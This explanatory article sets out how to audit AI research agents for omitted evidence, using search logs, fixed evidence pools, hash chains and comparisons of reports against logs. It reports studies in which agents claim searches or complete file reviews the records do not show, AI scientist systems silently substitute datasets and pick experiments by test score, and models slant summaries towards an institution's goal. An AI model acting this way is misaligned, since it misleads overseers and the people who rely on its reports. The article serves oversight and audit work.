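# Auditing what an AI system left out, using search logs and evidence sampling

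## How a report can be true, well cited and still misleading

Auditing an AI system for omissions means checking whether a report it wrote leaves out evidence its reader needed. These systems are mostly research agents, which are language models that take a question, write their own search queries, open some of the results, and deliver an answer, summary or paper with citations. Some also run experiments or analyse data. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, observes that users of such agents increasingly read the agent's account of its work instead of checking the work itself. Omissions from the account therefore tend to go uncorrected.

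An omission is any relevant evidence the report does not mention, whether the system hid it, neglected it or never found it. An omission is material if including the evidence would change a reasonable reader's conclusion.

### What a citation check covers

Overseers ask AI systems for sources because they often cannot judge a claim directly. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained an early model to browse the web and collect references for its answers. They explained that a technical or vague claim is very hard to assess on its own. It is much easier to judge whether a given set of sources supports the claim, and human graders agree with each other more often on that question. But they warned that their procedure rewarded the model for picking references that graders would find convincing, even where those references misrepresented the balance of the evidence. They expected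 the problem to grow with more capable models and more subjective questions.

Citation checking has since become largely automatic. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built a program that pairs each claim in a report with its citation, fetches the cited page, and tests whether the link opens, whether the page is on the same topic, and whether it supports the facts in the claim. They ran it on 14 models available in early 2026. The leading commercial models' links opened at least 94% of the time and led to a relevant page at least 80% of the time, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. When the models were allowed longer searches, with the cap on tool calls (such as searches and page fetches) raised from 2 to 150, the supported share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The check is worth running because it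 catches many unsupported claims.

A report can get a perfect score from the checker and still omit important evidence, because the checker looks at one claim and one cited page at a time and never opens a page the report doesn't cite. It is a soundness check, which tests whether a report's claims are true and supported by their sources. Finding omissions requires a completeness check, which tests whether the report leaves out evidence it should have included.

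The two words come from logic, where a proof system is sound if everything it proves is true and complete if it can prove everything that is true. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, carried the pair over to AI speech. One aim is to make it likelier that anything a system states is true; the other is to make it likelier that the system would state any given truth when asked. Written as implications, with S standing for a statement:

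- Soundness: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Completeness: if S is true and someone asks about it, then the system states S.

Evans and colleagues proposed a standard, "narrow truthfulness", that penalises only false statements. It disregards how a listener reacts and almost always lets the system stay silent. They also described a broader ideal that forbids misleading people with true statements, but set it aside as too vague to enforce.

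No report can state every truth, so someone has to decide what a complete report would cover. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks related to deception by language models and found that all 50 tested for fabrication, while only 18% tested for omission. The paper attributes this gap to the fact that a test for omission must specify what the model should have said. An auditor can specify this by fixing an evidence pool, the set of documents against which to judge completeness, before the audit begins.

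Some less laborious substitutes examine only the report. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a framework for auditing research tools, counts an answer to a debate question as one-sided if it has no statements in favour or no statements against. This catches the crudest cases, but a report with nine favourable studies and one feeble objection passes, whatever the proportions in the literature.

### The coin and the selection rule

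GreaterWrong's *Filtered Evidence*, a topic page for posts from the forum LessWrong, defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the standard example. A coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both possibilities are equally likely at the outset. A reporter who never says anything false flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads?

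Suppose the reporter had decided in advance to announce those three flips whatever they showed. Each head is twice as likely from a heads-biased coin as from a tails-biased one, so three heads give odds of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, in favour of the heads-biased coin, a probability of about 0.89. A reader who takes the announcement at face value reaches the same probability.

Now suppose the reporter names every head and no tails. The seven flips left out must then have been tails. The odds that the coin favours heads become 2³ to 2⁷, or 1 to 16, and the probability drops to about 0.06. Davis (2019) works through both calculations in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* to show how widely two careful readers' conclusions can differ when they read the same true report.

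A reporter trying to persuade the reader might follow another rule and announce three randomly chosen heads whenever at least three turn up. The reader then learns only that there were at least three heads. A heads-biased coin produces that result with probability 0.9966 and a tails-biased coin with probability 0.7009. The ratio is about 1.4 to 1, which raises the reader's probability that the coin is heads-biased from 0.5 to only 0.59.

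The announcement is the same in all these cases, and only the rule for selecting flips differs. A fact-checker with a recording of the named flips would confirm the whole announcement. Davis points out that a reader who knows the rule is never misled, but one who is mistaken about it can be badly misled, and that having more flips to choose from makes this worse. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time will still produce about 100 tails in 10,000 flips, and a selective reporter can accurately cite all 100. An agent searching the web has a far larger pool to select from.

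A listener can also learn from when a speaker stops. In the comments under the original post, Yudkowsky describes a clever advocate who makes only true points for one side. The listener's confidence in that side should rise with each point, then fall sharply when the advocate moves to the conclusion, because the listener then learns that no more points are coming. The reader of a finished report has little evidence of why the agent stopped. A short list of supporting studies may mean that the agent stopped early or that it searched for hours and found nothing else.

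None of this justifies discarding filtered evidence. Yudkowsky's essay warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore whatever one dislikes, and three coin flips truthfully reported as heads did come up heads. But the reader doesn't know the rule used to select the evidence, and a search log is an attempt to supply it. The log records the queries, the results returned, the documents the system opened and the point at which it stopped. One log shows only what the rule did on one occasion, but that is far more than the report reveals.

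Abram Demski argued in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) that, in general, no computation can let a reader without the log infer the reporting rule from the report, however careful the reader is. He treats each possible reporting rule as a program that outputs statements. If the reader is certain that the reporter is honest, the reader's probability for any claim must be at least as high as the probability that the reporter will ever make that claim; otherwise the reader's beliefs contradict each other. To keep those beliefs consistent, the reader has to work out, for every program under consideration, whether it will ever output the claim. No general method can do this for arbitrary programs, for the same reason that none can tell whether an arbitrary program will halt. A reader who takes a wide enough range of rules seriously therefore cannot have beliefs that are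 both computable and fully consistent.

This is a worst-case result. The coin example has only a few possible rules, so the reader needs just one line of arithmetic, and someone reading a literature review doesn't have to consider every possible program. But the task gets harder as the reader has to consider more rules, and a record of the process narrows the possibilities. The reader can start from what the system searched for and opened, and has to guess less about why it wrote what it did.

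### Where the evidence drops out

Suppose a hospital asks a research agent whether a dietary supplement prevents confusion in elderly patients after surgery. The agent has access to a database of published trials and to the hospital's anonymised records. It answers that the supplement works, and it cites four real trials.

The agent may never have searched for some of the evidence. If its queries all resembled "supplement prevents confusion after surgery", it would have missed trials filed under the compound's chemical name or as safety studies. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how such a gap widens when an early supporting document prompts similar queries, and the agent opens more supporting results and stops before it finds a counterexample. They gave a publicly available research agent the same documents in two orders, supporting evidence first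 or opposing evidence first, on 36 debate-style tasks. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average stance of the first two documents the agent read differed by 0.58 between the two orders. The paired runs began with the same query, but by the fourth round the queries differed in 63.9% of pairs.

Other evidence appears in the search results, but the agent never opens it. For example, a query might return twenty trials, of which the agent opens the top five and misses the eleventh, a large trial that found no benefit. Skipping most results is normal and often sensible, but agents also skip documents when told to read everything. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review, each small enough to fit in the model's context. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, even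 though a single distinctive line from a file was enough to count as touching it.

The agent may also read a document and leave it out, say a trial in which patients on the supplement fell more often. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) notes that Google's research tool often did not mention many of the sources it had collected, although the comparison covered only a small number of reports. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) defines the gap as the number of relevant pages visited minus the number cited. It also warns that the logs vendors release may be incomplete, and that OpenAI in particular seems to trim them. A gap is a reason to check the uncited pages, but it does not prove that the report is misleading, since many of those pages are duplicates or add nothing.

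Agents that run experiments can also leave out results. The hospital's agent might analyse the patient records six ways, find a benefit in two of them, and report only one of the two. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in papers that AI agents wrote, reviews evidence of invention, which a soundness check can expose. It also cites two case studies from 2026 that point to selection among real results. An auditor needs more than the paper to find such selection. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, compared automated judges with human experts on 50 research runs. A judge that could open the code, logs and data found 80.7% of the failures that the experts had marked, while a judge that saw only the transcript found 63.5%. The better judge also used a detailed rubric, so access to the files explains only part of the difference.

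Finally, the agent can overstate the evidence it mentions. One of the four trials found a slight benefit in patients under 70, but the agent writes that the supplement "prevents confusion in the elderly". A reader who opens the source can catch this. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examines claims that an existing paper nearly answers a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 such claims about papers that the researchers had supplied.

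Misleading emphasis is harder to catch because the report can still include every fact. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave twelve model configurations six true facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for a summary. Some prompts added that an institution wanted to encourage a particular choice. This goal hardly affected which facts the models included. The largest shift towards favourable facts was about a tenth of one fact per summary. But in all twelve configurations, the goal moved favourable facts towards the front and softened or sharpened the wording in the institution's favour. The result is only limited reassurance about omission, because six short facts fit easily into a summary, whereas an agent with two hundred documents has to leave most of them out.

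Each kind of loss leaves a different trace, and the trace determines which procedure can find it.

| Loss | Trace | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Never searched for | Only the queries | A second, independent search |
| Returned but not opened | A title in the logged results | Sampling the passed-over documents; correcting for selective reading with logged probabilities |
| Read but not reported | A document in the log that the report does not mention | Comparing the log with the report |
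| Tried but not reported | Code and outputs from the run | Comparing the run's files with the report |
| Reported too strongly | The cited source | Checking the source; giving an opposing model the same sources |

An overseer can also ask a second model what is missing, whatever the kind of loss, though models have trouble noticing absences.

### Deliberate omission and neglect

A system omits evidence deliberately when it does so to serve some objective, and by neglect when the cause is a weak search, an early stop or a habit from training. Shi and colleagues give the example of a model telling a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack accurate information, it may have learned in training to agree with users, or it may be pursuing a goal such as keeping the user engaged. The answer reads the same in each case, so an auditor has to look elsewhere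 for evidence of the cause, for instance by changing the model's incentives and checking whether its answers change, or by inspecting its reasoning or internal states.

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) codes withholding as deceptive only if there is evidence that the model was trying to give someone a seriously wrong picture or to keep one in place. Showing that the model could have disclosed the fact is not enough. Rocchia cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 reported on a log where one query had never returned its results. None of its 200 reports flagged the missing data, and adding an instruction to be honest made no difference. When asked directly whether any data were missing, the model identified the gap every time. It was therefore able to identify the gap, but may not have treated it as something to mention.

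Most audit procedures don't need to establish whether an omission was deliberate. An auditor who draws a random sample from the discarded documents counts the relevant ones the same way in either case. Smyth and colleagues used a measure that requires no inference about intent and still found harm, since agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. The cause matters more when someone has to fix the system, because better search instructions may correct neglect but do little against a system with a reason to hide things. It also matters when the system can anticipate the audit. A strategic agent, unlike a negligent one, could word its queries to keep a damaging trial out of the log. The economic theory of strategic disclosure helps to analyse this possibility.

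## Fixing the evidence pool and the search log before the work begins

Economists who study strategic disclosure often start with a buyer who knows that the seller of a used car has had it inspected and can't forge the findings. If the seller doesn't show the findings, the buyer can assume they were bad. That inference is much weaker if the seller may never have ordered an inspection. Someone reading an AI system's report is usually in this weaker position, because they don't know what evidence the system had. An overseer can change that by fixing the evidence pool and the contents of the search log before the system starts work.

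### Choosing the pool

The most tightly defined pool is a closed archive, such as a hospital's library of trials. The auditor can list every document in it, so a relevant trial missing from the report is a definite omission. The auditor can also read a random sample of the archive to estimate how much relevant evidence the system missed. According to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, Deep Research users can switch off web search and limit a report to files, email or other sources they select. OpenAI's web search documentation describes a looser restriction, which lets developers limit searches to as many as 100 web domains, or to pages OpenAI has already cached or indexed. Auditing against a closed archive establishes nothing about evidence outside it, so a one-sided report would pass if a manufacturer had filled the archive with its own favourable trials.

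The pool can instead be everything the search tool returned during the run. This requires no extra collecting, and it lets an auditor check whether the agent ignored documents it had retrieved. But the agent's queries determine what is in the pool. An agent that searches badly gets a small pool that is easy to cover, and the audit doesn't count the documents its searches missed as omissions.

For many questions the relevant pool is the open web, which nobody can list in full, so the auditor has to work from a sample, for instance by having another person or model search separately. A relevant document in the sample but not in the report proves there is a gap. If there is no such document, the auditor can only say that the gap is probably small, and only for the kinds of document the second search could have reached.

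The same report can score very differently against different pools. Suppose the hospital's archive holds 30 relevant trials, the agent's searches return 12 of them, and its report uses 9. Recall, here the share of relevant documents that the report uses, is 75% (9/12) against the returned results but 30% (9/30) against the archive. If the web holds another 10 relevant trials, recall against the archive and the web together is 22.5% (9/40). An overseer therefore has to name the pool before judging whether the report is complete. The overseer can also name two pools, using the returned results to judge what the agent selected and the archive to judge how well it searched.

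### Deciding which omissions are material

Most relevant documents don't belong in a short report, so the overseer also needs a written rule for material omissions. For the hospital's question about the supplement, it might be:

- The report must mention every randomised trial in the archive that had at least 100 patients and measured confusion after surgery, whatever the result.
- The report must mention any trial in which patients taking the supplement suffered more serious harm than the others.
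- Any other omission is material if putting the evidence back would reverse the recommendation or change the estimated benefit by more than a quarter.

An auditor can check a trial's size and its record of harms quickly. Judging whether a document would reverse the recommendation is harder, so two reviewers should decide separately, before they learn whether the report cites it. They should also apply the test to the omitted documents as a group. Ten small trials that found no benefit might each be immaterial but together outweigh the four trials in the report.

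The rule has to be set before the work begins because either side could otherwise change it to suit their case. An auditor who has already read the report can always find a missing paper and call it essential, and a developer can dismiss any missing paper as marginal. If the question changes during the work, the overseer can amend the rule and record the date and the reason.

### What the log contains

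A short log for the hospital's question might look like this:

| Time | Event | Record | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:02 | Start | Trial archive, copy of 1 December, 412 documents; limit of 20 searches | Harness |
| 09:00:31 | Search 1 | "supplement prevents confusion after surgery"; 20 results, saved in order | Harness |
| 09:00:58 | Opened result 1 | All 6,200 words; selection probability 0.90 | Harness |
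| 09:01:40 | Opened result 4 | Abstract only, 250 of 5,800 words; selection probability 0.45 | Harness |
| 09:02:15 | Search 2 | "supplement falls adverse events"; error, rate limit reached | Harness |
| 09:02:51 | Search 3 | "supplement delirium no benefit"; 0 results | Harness |
| 09:03:20 | Passed over result 11 | Never opened; selection probability 0.05 | Harness |
| 09:03:20 | Reason for passing over result 11 | "Less relevant than the others" | Model |
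| 09:03:44 | Stop | Model ended the search after 3 of 20 permitted searches | Harness |

An auditor can see at once that the search for falls failed and that the agent never repeated it.

The log should record each query exactly as the agent sent it, along with the time, the search tool and its settings, because small differences in the tool can change the results. *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021), a standard for reporting literature searches, points out that researchers can search the medical database MEDLINE through at least ten platforms with different search features. General web search engines may also personalise their results.

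The search log should list results in ranked order, including those the agent never opened. If it recorded only that a search returned 20 results, an auditor couldn't see that result 11 was a large trial that found no benefit. Because web pages change, the harness should also save the text the tool returned, or at least enough to identify that version of the page.

For each document the agent opened, the log should show how much of the text reached the model. In a forum post, *Deep Research sourcing unrelated random Ads*, a user of OpenAI's research tool complained that they could not tell which files in an archive the tool had read and which had merely come up. The user asked for a log with four levels of access: listed only, metadata only, partial text and full text. Even a full-text entry shows only that the model received the text, which it may not have used.

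Software can establish that the agent passed over a document or read it without citing it, but the reason can come only from the model and is a claim for the auditor to test. A fixed set of reasons, such as "duplicate", "wrong patients" or "no access", is easier to count and compare than free text.

Failed searches need their own entries in the log. Anthropic's documentation, *Web search tool*, explains that a search that hits a rate limit still returns the HTTP status code for success, with the error inside the response. A search that works but matches nothing returns an empty list. Software that logs only the status code would record both as successes, but only the empty list provides even weak evidence that no matching trials exist. The log should also cover abandoned analyses and every run of the agent. If the operator ran the agent five times and delivered only the most favourable report,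 an auditor needs the records of all five runs.

Some systems can supply selection probabilities, the chance that the system would open each document at each step. If the harness chooses documents by a weighted random draw, it can record the exact probabilities. For an ordinary model, someone would have to estimate them, perhaps by repeating the same choice many times. An auditor can later use them to correct for selective reading.

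The last entry should record why the search stopped. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of searches, and OpenAI limits how much text its search tool returns unless the developer lifts the limit. An agent that hit a cap may have had promising queries left. The agent in the specimen stopped on its own with 17 searches unused, so an auditor has more reason to ask what those searches would have found.

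### Who writes the log

The harness, the ordinary software that runs the model's searches, can record each query and result as it passes through. An overseer could also ask the model to describe its search. This takes little effort, and the description can include reasons that software can't observe, but it is another report by the same system and can contain the same omissions.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information gets corrupted on its way through a research system. The study tested three open-source systems on 20 tasks, each system having several agents that search, take notes and write. In Nvidia's AI-Q, there were mistakes in 3.8% of the excerpts copied word for word from web pages, 62.0% of the sentences in model-written summaries of search results, and 70.8% of the sentences in the researcher agent's notes. These numbers somewhat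 exaggerate the difference, because a summary or note could fail for a missing citation, whereas an excerpt only had to be faithful to its source document. Models can also summarise accurately when the task is narrow. In another of the systems, MS-Agent, summaries of single pages had mistakes only 0.9% of the time. Still, the log should hold the raw results, because an auditor who has only an agent's notes can't tell which sentences are wrong.

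Model-written accounts can also describe work that never happened. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three models in two agent frameworks on 465 tasks, producing 2,790 trajectories, or step-by-step records of an agent's actions and messages. They divided each trajectory into spans, stretches of work with a single aim such as finding a source or comparing candidates. Two language models proposed which spans contained harmful errors, and human experts checked the proposals against the record. They counted a judgement as an error only if it was mistaken or unsupported and affected the path to the answer.

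At least one span contained such an error in 67.7% of all trajectories, and in 36.9% of those that reached the right answer. Errors were rare in retrieval spans (2.9%) but common where the agent chose between candidates (60.5%) or wrote its final answer (51.8%). The annotators didn't count a failed search as an error in itself, so the low figure for retrieval doesn't mean that the agents found everything they should have.

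In one of the successful runs, the task was to name an essay by a historian who had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. The main agent delegated the search to a worker agent, which reported a comprehensive search and named a historian who it said had given the seven talks. The trajectory contains no tool calls by the worker that match this claim, and several of the talks weren't clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the claim, added that it had verified further details, and repeated all of this in its final report. The essay title was correct, so a check of the answer alone would have found nothing wrong. A log written by the worker would probably have listed the comprehensive search too.

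The missing tool calls don't quite prove that the worker invented its search, because real agent logs can have missing records and incomplete tool outputs, as Wang and colleagues note. The harness should number every event, including those of worker agents, so that such gaps are visible. The auditor can also compare the number of searches in the log with the number on the provider's bill, since Google and Anthropic both charge per search.

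In a good log, therefore, the harness records the actions and the model adds its reasons in entries marked as the model's, as in the specimen.

### Making later changes visible

An operator could still edit the log after the run. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different fingerprint. For each log entry *eᵢ*, the harness computes

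*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)*

where *H* is the hash function and *hᵢ₋₁* is the fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone alters entry 5, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. The operator could recompute the whole chain or cut off its end, so the harness has to send the final fingerprint and the number of entries to an outside party as soon as the run finishes. The overseer can deposit fingerprints of the pool and the materiality rule in the same way before the run begins.

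A valid chain proves that nobody has changed the log since the deposit, but not that the entries were true when the harness wrote them or that the harness captured every search. The chain would still be valid if the agent had reached the web by a route outside the harness, or if the operator had run the job five times and deposited only one log. Registering each run before it starts would reveal the extra runs, provided that the operator can't run the agent without registering.

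### Existing standards

Medical researchers have long had to show how they searched. In a systematic review, they try to gather all the studies on a question, and their conclusions depend on what the search found. The 16-item checklist by Rethlefsen and colleagues sets out what reviewers should report, including every search strategy "copied and pasted exactly as run", the date of the last search, any limits and the reasons for them, and the number of records from each source. Reviewers who screen only the first few results of a web search should report and justify the cut-off.

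Reviewers can also use the checklist with PRISMA-P, a companion standard for review protocols, to plan a search. Many teams register their protocol publicly before they begin, so readers can compare the plan with what the team did. An overseer can register the evidence pool and the materiality rule in the same way.

An AI audit needs more detail than these rules require. PRISMA-S requires the total number of records but not the ranked list, and because it covers only searching, it doesn't require a record of how much of each document anyone read. Compliance is also a problem, since Rethlefsen and colleagues cite research showing that even among reviews with librarian co-authors, only 64% include reproducible searches. AI systems have an advantage here because a harness can fill in most of the record automatically.

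A perfect log of searches still doesn't show which document supports which claim. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that research agents also produce a map of their evidence. Each source in the map has an identifier, an address, an excerpt and a time. Links run from the sources through steps of reasoning to the claims, and each is labelled with a relation such as "supports" or "contradicts". The proposal has four measures:

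- Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to sources.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between retrieved sources that the system detects and reports.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

Coverage, soundness and audit effort all start from claims already in the report, so they miss omissions just as a citation check does. Contradiction transparency can expose an omitted trial only if the agent retrieved it. If four pairs of retrieved sources conflict and the report mentions one of those conflicts, contradiction transparency is 1/4.

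Rasheed and colleagues argue that logs alone are not enough because they record what an agent did but not why. They point to The AI Scientist, an automated research system that presented a training method as more efficient although it had used more computing power. Outside evaluators spent hours going through code and logs to work out what had happened. The argument for a map linking claims to evidence is strong, but the model would have to supply much of the map's reasoning, so the map would share the weakness of model-written logs. The proposal also includes only a small worked example and no trial with real auditors. For now, such a map is best used as an index to the harness's log.

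### What commercial search tools disclose

Many developers use a search tool that an AI company hosts, so their harness can record only what the company returns. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic currently document quite different levels of disclosure to developers:

| Company | Queries | Pages found but not cited | What the model read |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usually, but not always | Full list of addresses, on request | Which pages the model opened or searched within |
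| Google | Yes | No list in the documented response | Not documented |
| Anthropic | Yes | Address, title and age of each result | Text in encrypted form, plus up to 150 readable characters per citation |

OpenAI's list is a marked improvement on its logs in 2025, when *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* suggested that the company might be trimming them. An auditor can remove the cited addresses from the list and check the rest. But OpenAI describes the list both as all the addresses "retrieved" and as all those the model "consulted", so an entry doesn't prove that the model read the page. The list is also unavailable through Chat Completions, another OpenAI interface.

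Google's interface shows an auditor what the model searched for and cited, but not what it found and rejected. Google also documents another response format that includes a list of web sources matched to passages in the answer, but the documentation doesn't indicate that this list includes rejected pages.

Anthropic provides the titles of uncited results, which are enough for an auditor to identify pages to open. But in newer versions of the tool, Claude by default writes code that filters the results before it reads them, so a listed page may never have reached the model. Developers can also choose a setting that removes the records of these filtered searches from the response, so anyone planning an audit should leave it off. The encryption also prevents an auditor from reading the text to see what the model saw, although Anthropic's system does reject encrypted text that someone has altered.

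Developers can avoid most of these limits by running the search themselves. Anthropic lets them supply results from their own search tool, and Claude cites these the way it cites ordinary web results. The harness then has the ranking and the full text. *The Attribution Crisis* adds that existing logging software, including the open standard OpenTelemetry, can already record a complete search trace, and that companies now only need to coordinate.

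### Privacy, trade secrets and copyright

Detailed logs can expose private information. A query may contain a patient's diagnosis, and a note on why the agent discarded a document may repeat the detail that made it unsuitable. *Nothing to See Here* (2026) examined AI-written documents for traces of 200 withdrawn items of information that the system was supposed to leave out. Of the traces that identified withdrawn personal information, 92.0% repeated it word for word. The study examined finished documents, but a log's free-text field for reasons could plausibly leak information in the same way.

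Fixed reason codes remove much of this risk. The operator can also keep the full log under restricted access, delete it after a set period, and publish only the counts and the final fingerprint. If the AI provider agrees to retain no data, the customer can still keep its own log. Such an agreement may limit the choice of tools, however. Anthropic excludes its code-based filtering from its zero-retention option and from its arrangements for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A hospital bound by either would have to use direct search, which also leaves a simpler record.

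Companies may object that logs reveal trade secrets, such as how a search engine ranks pages or which drug a client is investigating. An auditor needs the ranked results but not the ranking formula. Systematic reviewers already accept this compromise. When a database's algorithm is secret, Rethlefsen and colleagues ask reviewers to name the tool and list the articles they ran it on, even if nobody can reproduce the results exactly. A client's queries are harder to keep secret, because the auditor has to see them to judge the search. The practical solution is to bind the auditor to confidentiality, but the public then has to trust the auditor.

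Storing whole pages in the harness raises copyright issues. The harness can instead keep the address, the time, a short excerpt and a fingerprint of the text. The auditor then fetches the page again and checks whether the fingerprint matches. If the page has changed or disappeared, the original text can't be recovered from the fingerprint, so the operator may need a licensed copy of important documents. Publishers could also benefit from better records. *The Attribution Crisis* argues that a transparent market for licensing or revenue-sharing is unlikely to develop without standard logs of what AI systems retrieve and cite.

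## Comparing the report with what the system read and tried

Once an auditor has a trustworthy log, the most direct completeness check is to compare it with the report. For each document the log shows the system opened and each analysis it ran, the auditor checks whether and how it appears in the report.

### The procedure

1. List every document the system opened and every analysis it ran, including failed and repeated runs.
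2. Mark which items reached the report. A document in the bibliography counts only if the text conveys what it found.
3. Write down the report's main conclusions with their hedges, then go through every item on the list for evidence for and against each one.
4. Put that evidence side by side and judge whether each conclusion survives, using the materiality rule fixed before the work began.

For the hospital's question about the supplement, the result might look like this:

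| Item in the log | In the report? | Bearing on "the supplement prevents confusion" |
|---|---|---|
| Four trials | Yes | For, though one found a benefit only in patients under 70 |
| Two trials, with 300 and 450 patients | No | Against: no benefit |
| One trial that recorded falls | No | Patients on the supplement fell more often and broke more bones |
| Three reviews of the four cited trials | No | Nothing new |
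| Analysis 1 of the patient records | Yes | For |
| Analysis 2 | No | For |
| Analyses 3 to 6 | No | Against: no benefit |

The report uses four of the ten documents, but the content of the other six matters more than the fraction, which would be the same if all six were duplicates. The hospital's rule requires the report to mention the two larger trials and the extra injuries, so those three omissions are material and the omission of the three reviews is not.

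The unreported analyses affect how to interpret the reported one. Suppose the supplement does nothing and each analysis has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. If the six analyses are independent, the chance that at least one shows a benefit is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A reader who knows of only one analysis will assume the chance was 5%.

A check that works from the report back to the records would miss all of this. In the last audit stage of *ARIS* (2026), an automated research system, a reviewer with no memory of the project compares the numbers in a finished paper with the raw result files. Using a fresh reviewer is sensible because the writer's account has not influenced it. But if a result was left out of the paper, this reviewer has no number to check. An earlier stage, which maps results to claims, is better able to catch the omission.

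A search log can clearly show evidence against the system's answer. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark that exposes research agents to misleading documents, closely examines three runs in which GPT-5.4 gave a false answer. In two, the searches had already returned records refuting that answer. One task was to choose a supplier, and the agent named the wrong one even though its ninth search had again returned a record of that supplier's late deliveries. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the runs don't show how often this happens.

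Doing the comparison by hand is slow. Rasheed and colleagues consider a research agent auditable only if checking its claims takes far less effort than producing them, and they count manual reconstruction from logs as a failure. Most recent work therefore uses another model for the comparison.

### Experiments that never reach the paper

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that logs help. It examines two open-source "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which devise experiments, run them and write a paper about the results.

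Luo and colleagues invented a task so that neither system could rely on remembered answers. Each example is a string of symbols, each with a shape and a colour. A hidden rule accepts only strings that meet several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth symbol is red". The system has to develop an algorithm that predicts which strings the rule accepts. Because the researchers wrote the rules and generated the data, they could set the difficulty and add errors wherever they liked.

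They looked for four problems. The first was a biased choice of test datasets. Agent Laboratory chose the first four of 20 datasets in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose more easy datasets when the prompt listed the best previous score on each one. The easiest of five tiers then made up 47.1% of its choices, compared with 18.0% without the scores.

The second was training on test data. Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a method that hadn't trained on them could score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes replaced the dataset with a smaller or invented one, and their papers did not always disclose it. The AI Scientist v2 did this in five of 20 runs, and in four of the five it reported an accuracy above 97%. The generated code recorded the substitution, but a reader with only the paper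 would have seen an excellent result.

The third was choosing a performance measure that made the results look better. They found no evidence of this, although the order in which the prompt listed the measures affected which ones the systems used.

The last problem, post-hoc selection, is the closest to omission. A system tries many experiments and reports the one that scored best on the test data. Researchers are supposed to keep test data aside until the end, because picking a winner by its test score inflates that score. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects and found five candidate experiments in each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They reversed the order of the test scores, left everything else unchanged, and had each system choose again. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices.

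Agent Laboratory's rate of choosing the candidate with the best training and validation scores fell from 78.5% of 200 choices to 43.5%. The AI Scientist v2's rate fell from 82.0% to 31.5%, and it chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores, which it had never chosen before, 49.0% of the time. This selection happens in the system's scoring step, without anyone deciding to hide anything, and the rejected experiments remain in the log.

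Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect these problems. For each problem, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a checklist for each problem. For post-hoc selection, it had to check whether the logs contained several runs and whether the paper reported only the one with the best test score. The researchers gave the auditor either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. In the results below, F1 combines the share of affected projects that the auditor flagged with the share of its flags that were correct; 1 is perfect.

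| Problem | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | F1, paper alone | F1, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Flattering measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 0.48 | 0.75 |

The auditor did about as well as chance when it had only the paper. Logs and code helped with every problem, though accuracy remained lowest for post-hoc selection. For that problem, they raised the share of affected projects the auditor caught from 32% to 67%, while its false-alarm rate rose only from 25% to 27%. At these rates, if one paper in ten had the problem, an auditor checking 1,000 papers would raise 67 correct alarms and 243 false ones, so only 22% of its alarms would be right.

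The test also has some weaknesses. Training on test data and choosing flattering measures were rare or absent in the real projects, so Luo and colleagues inserted these flaws by hand and edited the logs to match, which may have made them easier to spot. The last question on the published checklist for post-hoc selection is whether the paper involves data leakage, apparently a copying error. If the auditor received the checklist in that form, the result for post-hoc selection may be too low. The auditor also got the logs and the code together, so the test can't show how much each contributed.

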